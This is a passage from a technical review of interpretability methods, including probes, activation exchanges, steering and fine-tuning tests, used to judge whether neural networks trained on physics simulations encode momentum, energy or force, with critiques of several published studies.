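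Liao and Cao's output measure may also miss some uses of energy. They track one coordinate of the prediction, which they describe as the one sensitive to the conserved quantity. Suppose this coordinate is the pendulum's angular velocity, and two pendulums are at the bottom of their swing with angular velocities 1 and −1. If the donor's energy corresponds to a speed of 2, a network that used energy to set the speed would predict about 2 and −2, so one output would rise by 1 and the other would fall by 1. The correlation with the change in energy would be zero, even though the network had used the energy both times.

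Computing the energy of the predicted state would avoid this problem, since that energy would rise in both cases. A ball's momentum has the same sign as its velocity, so the problem doesn't arise for momentum.

### Why linear momentum is awkward

Liao and Cao found a strong effect when they tested the linear momentum of two bodies joined by a spring, but they do not count this as the network using momentum. The bodies have unit mass, so their total momentum is the sum of their velocities, and the network outputs both velocities. Each output is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. Adding the two sets of weights gives a direction along which the predicted momentum can be read, so overwriting the value along it must change the predicted velocities. This would happen in any network that outputs velocities, whatever it computes internally. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg exclude such cases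 by requiring that the quantity not be readable from the output.

Liao and Cao report the effect as a correlation of −1.02, which is impossible because correlations lie between −1 and 1. Elsewhere they give −0.69 for the same system, and −0.71 for the wave's momentum. The minus sign is also puzzling, since raising the momentum should raise the predicted velocities. They mention that the sign can be negative but do not explain why it is here.

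Their main evidence that the relation between the quantity and the output matters comes from changing the output. When the output was asinh(P), a nonlinear function of the momentum P, the effect became 0.60. They argue that only the algebra of the output changed, so the network now really used the momentum. But the new output came from another head trained on frozen activations, this time to output a function of momentum, so the task had changed too. Also, asinh(P) is nearly linear for small values (asinh of 0.5 is 0.48) and always rises with P, so an edit that raises P raises asinh(P) for much the same reason that it changes the sum of the velocities.

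The problem is clearer in Poseidon-B, where Liao and Cao also tested the sum of one velocity component over the whole flow, which is proportional to the fluid's total momentum in that direction if its density is constant. A probe recovered this sum almost perfectly at the deepest level of the encoder (R² of 0.998) and near the output (1.000). Exchanging it gave a correlation of 0.06 at the deep level and 0.36 near the output, where the effect was seven times that of a random direction. Exchanging kinetic energy had almost no effect in either place.

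The result near the output could be an effect of the output's form, as in the spring network. The result at the deep level looks like better evidence that the model ignores momentum, but the prediction could still use momentum that bypasses the edited layer. Poseidon-B is a U-Net, a design in which connections carry information from early layers directly to late ones.

An experimenter can reduce the problem in the two-ball system by having the network output positions and varying the masses between trajectories, so that no fixed weighted sum of the outputs gives the total momentum. Testing in an early layer also helps, because the later layers must then process the altered value before it reaches the output.

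### Copies of the same quantity

An exchange can also miss a quantity that the network uses. Suppose a layer holds two copies of the momentum and the later layers average them. If the direction captures only one copy, overwriting it changes the prediction by only half as much as it should. Joseph and colleagues found direction of motion spread over dozens of dimensions, so this could realistically happen.

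Liao and Cao saw something similar when they varied the width of the pendulum network. With a head trained for the energy, the correlation rose from 0.36 with 4 activations to 0.70 with 16, then fell to 0.19 with 64, although the probe's R² stayed at 0.98 from 16 activations on. They attribute the fall to extra copies in wider networks. A more conservative way of estimating the effect also reduced the pendulum's positive result from 0.97 to 0.17. Because the measure varies this much, a small positive effect is hard to interpret.

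They treat their positive values as lower bounds for this reason, but the values near zero may be too low for the same reason. Their best evidence against this is that overwriting 5 or 16 directions at once in the pendulum network affected next-state prediction about as much as overwriting random directions. The experimenter can run the same test by overwriting several of the directions with the lowest λ in the label-free search at once, then comparing the effect with that of overwriting an equal number of random directions.

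### When the exchange predicts failure on new data

Liao and Cao also give a practical reason to run the test. They trained twelve models on a task with a shortcut, a pattern that gave the right answer in training but not elsewhere. A probe recovered the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00, but on data where the shortcut failed, six models had an accuracy of 0.14 and six had 1.00. The difference between the correlation for a trained head and the correlation for the model's own output separated the two groups. It was −0.13 for one group and 0.66 for the other.

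The correlation of 0.97 between this difference and accuracy is less precise than it sounds, because it mostly reflects the gap between two groups of six models. The result is still useful because the exchange detected the shortcut, which the probe missed. An equivalent test for momentum would check whether networks that respond correctly to the exchange also predict better when the masses lie outside the training range.

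### Four criteria from 2024

An earlier study had already combined probes with interventions on a physics problem. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, proposed four criteria for deciding whether a transformer uses a particular method, based on an intermediate quantity that the method needs:

1. A probe can recover the quantity from the activations.
2. Networks that hold the quantity more clearly also predict better.
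3. The quantity explains almost all the variance of the activations somewhere in the network.
4. Changing the quantity inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

They developed the criteria on a simple task. Each sequence had its own hidden slope w. The transformer saw several pairs of x and y = wx, then had to predict y for a new x. They trained 25 transformers, with one to five layers and 2 to 32 activations per layer. The larger ones usually held w in a readable form, but the smaller ones often did not.

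A transformer can predict y = wx without computing w. Given one pair (x₁, y₁) and a new input x₂, it can compute w = y₁/x₁ and multiply by x₂, or it can compute x₂/x₁ and multiply by y₁. Similarly, a network can predict collisions from the ratio of the masses without computing a momentum.

For the fourth criterion, they fitted a probe in reverse, to predict the activations from w and w². They then replaced the real activations with the reverse probe's predictions for w = 0.5 and checked whether the outputs corresponded to a slope of 0.5. This worked in 4 of the 25 transformers, partly worked in 5 and failed in 16. In some of the partial successes, the transformer had stored w², and the outputs split between slopes of 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same square. Replacing a momentum variable stored without its sign would split the outputs in the same way.

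They then applied the criteria to a mass on a spring. The transformer received its position and velocity at up to 65 moments and had to predict the next state. The frequency ω and the time step Δt differed between sequences, so it had to work them out from the earlier states. Without friction, the exact rule is

x′ = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

v′ = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt)

The coefficients of x and v in this rule form a table of four numbers called the matrix exponential. Kantamneni and colleagues compared it with the coefficients of two approximate methods, one that combines several earlier states and one that adds up successively smaller corrections. The matrix exponential scored highest on every criterion. At best, a probe recovered it with an R² of 0.84, and it explained 78% of the variance of the activations. When they replaced the activations with those predicted from it, 18 of the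 25 transformers still did better than guessing the average, compared with 11 for each of the other methods. Changing Δt in the coefficients also changed the predictions as if the data had a different time step.

This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, though a constant guess is easy to beat. Each method's coefficients also depend on the same ω and Δt, so evidence for one is partly evidence for the others. Kantamneni and colleagues checked this by building artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, and found that the other two methods scored about as well as they did in the real transformers. The results were much weaker for a spring with friction, where the best method explained only 16% of the variance. The researchers suggest that the transformer may have used a method they had not considered.

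The transformer trained on the spring does not receive the coefficients as input and cannot predict well without something equivalent to them, whereas a network trained on Liao and Cao's pendulum can do without the energy. A test for momentum is more likely to succeed if the network similarly requires momentum to predict well. An experimenter who wants to know whether the method works at all could therefore start with a quantity that the task requires, such as velocity in a network that receives only positions.

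The second criterion is easy to add to a momentum search because it requires only several networks of different sizes. The third is too strict for most networks, because a layer that predicts the motion of two balls must also hold their positions and velocities.

### Steering a fluid model between regimes

An experimenter can steer a network by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations instead of exchanging values between states. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Physics Steering* on Walrus, a large transformer trained to predict the next state of many kinds of simulated physical systems, including fluids.

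They took simulations of two layers of fluid sliding past each other. In some the flow formed vortices, and in others it stayed smooth. They averaged Walrus's activations over each group and subtracted the smooth average from the vortex average. Adding the difference to the activations during a smooth simulation produced vortices, and subtracting it from a simulation with vortices removed them. Creating vortices in a smooth flow rules out the possibility that the edit merely suppresses all change. That could have explained the removal, because Walrus predicts changes from one state to the next, and suppressing them would keep vortices from forming.

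The difference between groups with strong and weak diffusion made the boundary between the fluids blurrier or sharper. The difference between the same simulations sampled at two frame rates made vortices form earlier or later. Some of these edits also worked on other systems. The vortex difference, averaged over all positions in the flow, increased rotation in a compressible gas and changed the moving spots of a chemical reaction into spirals.

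This is limited evidence about Walrus's own computation. Fear and colleagues edited the last block before the decoder, which turns activations into output. As with linear momentum, the edit may therefore have acted on the predicted picture more than on any variable used to compute it. They report no random-direction control, judged the results by looking at the predicted flows, and acknowledge that it is unclear how physical the altered flows are. For example, when they kept the differences between positions, subtracting the vortex difference reversed the pattern of high and low pressure, whereas weaker vortices should have flattened it. Strong steering also distorted the velocity and pressure.

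The method is easy to apply to momentum. The experimenter can subtract the average activations for states with momentum −3 from those for momentum 3, add the difference to the activations in an early layer, and compare the network's prediction with a simulation that starts from the higher momentum. Such an exact check is rarely possible for fluids, because nobody can say precisely what a smooth flow with added vortices should look like.

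### Steering video models

Kneifl and colleagues steered three video generators with the probes they had used to read a rolling ball's motion. They generated videos in which the ball rolled left, then repeated each one from the same random starting noise while pushing the activations towards the probe's rightward direction. In all three generators, some of the balls then rolled right. Pushing towards the leftward direction never made a ball roll right. Steering changed the direction more often than stating in the prompt that the ball rolls right, which worked in 30% of cases for Wan 2.1, 4% for Open-Sora 2.0 and 1.7% for CogVideoX-1.5.

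The leftward control shows that pushing the activations doesn't by itself reverse the ball. But if the ball already rolls left, the network's activations may be close to the leftward direction, in which case the control changed little. Pushing in a random direction would have been a stricter test.

Steering worked only for the rolling direction. Probes for momentum and other quantities scored well on activations averaged over the ball's position, but adding a probe's direction to the activations everywhere in the video had no useful effect. Fitting separate weights for every place and moment would take far more than the 200 videos available. So momentum can be read from these generators' activations, but nobody has shown that the generators use it.

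The choice of layer to edit also matters. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that in video generators, probes for physical plausibility did best in the middle layers, while disturbing the early layers changed the generated video most. In a small version of Wan, the effect of disturbance peaked around the fourth to sixth blocks. An exchange at only the layer with the highest R² could therefore miss the layers where the quantity most affects the output.

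*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports a much cleaner result, but it is weaker evidence. Alam trained a probe on VideoMAE, a 12-layer video encoder, to distinguish physically possible from impossible videos. Its accuracy was highest at layer 5, at 70%. Adding the probe's weights to the activations at that layer pushed the estimated probability that a video was impossible to 1, and subtracting them pushed it to 0.

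But the estimate came from the same probe. Adding a probe's weights to the activations always raises its output, in any network, so the result was certain in advance. Alam also found that the edit had no effect in layers 6 to 11 and concluded that the network's representation of physics is localized in layer 5 and earlier. But an edit in a later layer cannot change what a probe reads at layer 5, because the network has already computed that layer. To test whether VideoMAE uses the direction, one would have to measure how the edit changes something computed later, such as the missing parts of the video that the model was trained to fill in.

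### Steering along a curve

All these edits move activations in a straight line, which can fail when a network stores a quantity along a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) show this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using a standard exercise in which a simulated car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley.

Their network receives a picture of the car and an action, such as accelerating left, and predicts the next picture. An encoder turns each picture into 64 activations, which a recurrent part combines with information from earlier steps. The researchers grouped pictures by the car's position, averaged the encoder's activations in each group and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the activations with points along the curve, moving in 20 steps from a position near the bottom of the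 valley to one high on the right slope. The predicted pictures showed the car moving smoothly between the two positions.

When the researchers moved the activations in a straight line between the same endpoints, the car became blurred or appeared in two places, then jumped to the end. Goodfire's May 2026 post about the same experiment, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, describes "voids" in the space of activations where the output becomes garbled. Some straight lines also pass through the activations for a different position, and the car then appears in that position.

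The pictures are the convincing part of the evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues also computed probabilities for each position, but they based them on the distance between the activations and the group averages. Activations that follow a curve through those averages will therefore produce an orderly sequence of positions regardless of how the rest of the network uses them.

The experiment changed position and not momentum. The encoder sees one picture at a time, so any variable for the car's velocity would have to be in the recurrent part, which the experiment did not steer. The car's mass is also fixed, so the experiment could not distinguish velocity from momentum.

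The same procedure would work for momentum in a recurrent network trained on balls of different masses. The experimenter would group states by true momentum, average the recurrent activations in each group, and fit a curve through the averages. They would then move the activations along the curve and compare the network's predicted positions with the simulator's. Each group needs a similar mix of velocities so that the curve doesn't track velocity instead of momentum. Varying the masses makes this possible, but only if all the momenta have the same sign. The grouping uses momentum labels, but only after the search is finished, so they can't influence which direction the search found.

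## What it means when no momentum is found

A search can fail to find momentum even when the network predicts well and the same code finds a planted variable in a control network. Four explanations then remain, each supported by a different observation.

| Explanation | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The network does not need momentum | The search succeeds on a network of the same design trained on a task that requires momentum |
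| The network holds an equivalent quantity | The search succeeds after the experimenter changes a rule, for example by requiring the candidate to stay the same when every mass doubles |
| The network holds momentum in a form the search cannot express | A nonlinear probe, or a linear probe on many directions, recovers momentum from the same activations |
| The measurement destroyed it | A linear probe recovers momentum before the suspect step of the procedure and fails after it |

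A successful probe does not show that the network relies on momentum, because a quantity can be readable in a network without affecting its output, as with energy in the pendulum network.

### Predicting motion without momentum

A network can predict the next position of an object perfectly without computing its momentum. Let h be the time step and aₙ the acceleration at step n. The velocity over the coming step is the velocity over the last step plus aₙh. Multiplying by h turns the velocities into distances, so xₙ₊₁ − xₙ = xₙ − xₙ₋₁ + aₙh², or

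xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁ + aₙh²

This is the Verlet formula, a rearrangement of the equation that the semi-implicit rule satisfies.

Suppose a spring of stiffness 3 joins the two balls from the earlier examples, and its stretch is 1. It pulls each ball towards the other with a force of 3, so the light ball accelerates at 3 and the heavy ball at −1. With a time step of 0.1:

| | Light ball (mass 1) | Heavy ball (mass 3) |
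|---|---|---|
| Previous position | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Present position | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Acceleration × h² | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Next position | 2 × 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.03 = 1.23 | 2 × 4.0 − 4.1 − 0.01 = 3.89 |

Calculating the momentum first gives the same answer with more work, because it means multiplying by the mass and then dividing by it again. The heavy ball's momentum is 3 × (−1) = −3. The force changes it by −0.3, to −3.3. Dividing by the mass gives a velocity of −1.1, which moves the ball to 3.89.

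The Verlet predictions still conserve total momentum. The velocities go from 2 and −1 to 2.3 and −1.1, and the total momentum is −1 before and after. A network's predictions can therefore conserve momentum without the network containing a variable for it.

Kantamneni and colleagues describe their probes as a way to find the by-products of whatever method a network uses. The Verlet formula has two, 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁ and the acceleration. Finding the first reveals little, because a probe can read it from the input. The acceleration depends on the stretch of the spring divided by the mass. It changes sign under reflection, stays the same under time reversal and boosts, and halves when the ball's mass doubles. If a search based on these transformation rules finds acceleration where the search for momentum failed, the network probably uses something like the Verlet formula.

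### Tasks that make momentum worth computing

Collisions between unequal masses can require something close to momentum, but only if the time step is long. With a short step, the input frames show the balls touching, compressing and separating, and the network can treat the contact force like a spring force. If one step spans the whole collision, there are no intermediate frames, and the network has to compute the centre-of-mass velocity V, which determines how the balls rebound.

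Training a network to predict many steps ahead in a single jump has a similar effect. The balls in the table have their centre of mass at (1 × 1.0 + 3 × 4.0) ÷ 4 = 3.25, and it moves at −0.25. Ten time units later it will be at 0.75, however often the spring has stretched and recoiled. To predict the balls' positions at that time, a network needs V or must simulate a hundred small steps in its layers. Training a network to predict one step and then running it a hundred times does not create this need.

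In both tasks V is enough. To make the total momentum itself useful, the experimenter could let the balls stick together and then brake them with a force that is the same in every trajectory. With a total momentum of −1 and a braking force of 0.5, they stop after 2 time units, whatever their masses. To predict the stopping time, a network needs only the total momentum and the force. If the search finds momentum in this network but not in one trained to predict a single short step, the second network most likely doesn't need momentum.

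### A network that learned to find contacts

*Emergence of Computational Structure in a Neural Network Physics Simulator* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) examines what a network of the second kind computes. The network is a small transformer trained to simulate 64 identical balls falling and settling in a box. Balls that overlap push each other apart like damped springs. The network receives every ball's position and velocity and outputs one acceleration per ball. A fixed formula, the semi-implicit rule, then updates the velocities and positions. The Verlet formula is therefore built in, and the network only has to compute the accelerations that contacts cause.

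They studied the attention heads, the parts of the transformer that pass information between balls. They measured how much of each head's attention went to balls within a small fixed distance. After training, heads in all five runs fell into two large groups, one scoring about 0.95 and the other about 0. Some partial detectors scored in between, including one that seemed to detect contacts only once the balls had nearly settled. One head at first detected contacts only near the floor and later almost everywhere.

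The network learned which balls touch, and the force depends on that. A search for momentum here would be pointless, because every ball has a mass of 1, so its momentum equals the velocity already in the input. The network also has little need to compute anything about a collision as a whole, because two balls stay in contact for about 14 of its time steps (0.07 seconds), calculated from the stiffness and mass that Hitchcock and colleagues list.

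The score measures closeness, and Hitchcock and colleagues did not switch heads off to see whether the predictions got worse. A follow-up, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, gives some evidence that the heads matter. It estimates how the network's error would respond to training data with more forceful collisions if only the attention heads' weights could vary. As the network learned to handle collisions, this estimate changed from an increase in error to a decrease. The same estimate for all the weights together did not clearly change.

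### Equivalents and forms that a linear search misses

If the network encodes an equivalent quantity instead, such as the centre-of-mass velocity, this is easy to check by searching again with the alternative mass rule. A form of momentum that the search cannot express is harder to diagnose, because the network may spread momentum over dozens of dimensions or multiply mass by velocity only in a later layer.

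*The Observer Effect in World Models* gives an argument about which quantities a linear probe should be able to read. Suppose a network predicts the next state by adding an update to the current one. If it predicts well and its last part is nearly linear, a weighted sum of the activations gives the update. Any quantity then changes over the step by roughly the update times the quantity's slope, or how fast the quantity changes with the state. A linear probe has fixed weights, so it can use only one average slope. Its error is at most a sum of two main terms, one that grows with the network's prediction error and another that grows with how much the slope varies between states.

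For one ball of constant mass, the slope of momentum with respect to velocity is always the mass, so a linear probe should read the change in momentum well. If some balls have mass 1 and others mass 3, no single slope fits both. The argument also covers only changes in momentum. Total momentum doesn't change, so a probe with every weight at zero correctly predicts its change, and the bound gives no reason to expect that a probe can read total momentum itself.

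### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

Some researchers test what a network has learned by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small new dataset. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied this to planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated 10 million systems of one star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position in each sequence. Half of the sequences used one-week steps and half used six-month steps. On new systems the predictions had an R² above 0.9999, and the one-step error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

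They then tested whether the network, when it learns something new, extrapolates from the quantities in Newton's theory (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They made 100 datasets of 100 examples, each with a different weighted sum of those quantities as the target, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. If the network extrapolated from the Newtonian state, each copy would give similar predictions for orbits in similar states. Instead, the copies often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

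Vafa and colleagues tested the network more directly, using forces. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. A simple comparison model, which was given the true state and averaged the forces at the two most similar labelled points, did well.

Finally, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 systems. They then applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's law. One formula, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), depended only on the planet's mass, and another depended only on the star's. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the comparison model all five times.

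Vafa and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the network behaves as if it built a different law for each sample. One fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set. The five unrelated formulas found for these samples show that no simple formula fitted the predictions, which already counts against the claim that the network learned Newton's law.

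The training task may explain much of this, because it hardly requires forces. Every orbit in the data is an ellipse, which Vafa and colleagues generated by solving Kepler's equation for the planet's place on the ellipse at each time. A network that works out the ellipse from earlier positions can predict later ones without calculating any force. The positions are also coarse, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). In a week the Sun's pull bends the Earth's path by about the width of one bin. For Neptune, 30 times farther out, the bend is 900 times smaller.

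The same pattern appeared in networks trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to output the board, it often placed pieces wrongly, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept only the information about the board that it needed to predict the next move.

If the task is the cause, changing the task should help. *The Observer Effect in World Models* describes a parallel study, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), in which transformers learned Newtonian physics almost perfectly when they were trained with continuous coordinates instead of bins, added noise, and a limit on how much of the past the network could use. This result is consistent with the explanation, because continuous coordinates remove the rounding and a short past makes it harder to fit an ellipse.

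### Reading the force without changing the network

*The Observer Effect in World Models* blames the fine-tuning instead. Its researchers repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with linear probes on the frozen network, whose weights stay as training left them. They scored each method on 50 test sets outside the training range:

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
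|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Nonlinear probe on the frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning every layer | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The nonlinear probe did better than the linear one in the early layers, but the linear probe caught up in the deeper layers. An experimenter who had searched only the early layers with only a linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the network lacked the information, when it was encoded nonlinearly.

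Fine-tuning changed the weights of the network's deeper layers by about 10%, and their activations no longer resembled the original ones. Among the units it changed most, the best correlation with a planet's speed or its distance from the star dropped by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to the data. All the fine-tuning examples came from a star of mass 1, whereas the original training had covered masses from 0.5 to 5.

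This is good evidence that the frozen network holds something close to the force in readable form, and that fine-tuning on narrow data can hide it. Several details make it weaker than the table suggests:

- The researchers chose the layer for the probe by its score on the same 50 test sets, which favours the probe.
- The probe appears to have had about 10,000 training examples with more variety than the fine-tuning data. Part of the gap may therefore come from the labels and not from unfreezing the weights.
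- They did not test an untrained copy of the network.
- A drop of 0.15 in a correlation is a modest loss, though they call it erasure.

Their claim to have recovered Newton's law is also overstated. The best formula from the frozen probe is 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, and the part they count as the law contains neither mass. Another of their formulas, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes the force grow with distance. On the real solar system, the probe did well for most planets, but its correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus and its error was about 70% for Uranus.

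The same study tested networks that predict three kinds of simulated fluid: a turbulent layer of gas, the outer envelope of a red supergiant star and a supernova. A frozen linear probe estimated the total internal energy under unfamiliar conditions. For the best network design, the correlation between the estimates and the true values was 0.83 on the turbulent layer and 0.91 on the supergiant. On the supernova, which every network predicted badly, no probe's correlation was much above 0.2.

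The turbulent layer is a poor test of what a network has learned, because its internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the whole area, and pressure is one of the inputs. A probe on the raw input that used the same weights at every location would have predicted the internal energy almost exactly. The raw-input probe that was tested scored only 0.32, probably because it had a separate weight for each of about 65,000 input values, while the probe on the activations used the same weights at every location.

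The supernova result is more useful because it shows that fine-tuning can make a quantity appear as well as disappear. Full fine-tuning reached a correlation of 0.71 and an error of 18% for the energy, against an error of 140% for the frozen probe, in a network that had not learned to predict the explosion. The extra training had presumably taught it the energy from the labels.

### What the two tests measure

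Vafa and colleagues test whether a network fine-tuned on a few examples extrapolates from them in line with Newton's theory. The frozen probe tests whether a weighted sum of the network's activations gives the force without any fine-tuning. A network can pass the probe test and fail the extrapolation test, because fine-tuning may build on whatever feature lowers the error fastest, and many features will lower it quickly when the examples are few and similar.

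The two results are therefore compatible. After retraining on a little force data, this network does not seem to generalise as Newton's law would, but that alone doesn't show that its activations contain nothing like force. Neither test shows whether the network uses force to predict orbits. Testing that would require swapping values between two orbits. Vafa and colleagues chose their test partly because a probe can't show which of several readable quantities a network uses, and the frozen probe has the same limitation.

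A cleaner comparison would train the probe and fine-tune the network on the same labelled points, from stars of many masses, and repeat both on an untrained copy of the network. If fine-tuning still failed where the probe succeeded, the change to the weights would be the likely cause.

A label-free search for momentum avoids this danger because it doesn't change the network's weights, but it can still lose momentum while processing the activations. For example, video networks' activations are often averaged over a whole clip. If the clip shows a ball on a spring completing full swings, the ball's momentum averages to zero, and so does the activation along any direction that tracks it. A labelled probe on the activations before and after averaging would show the loss.
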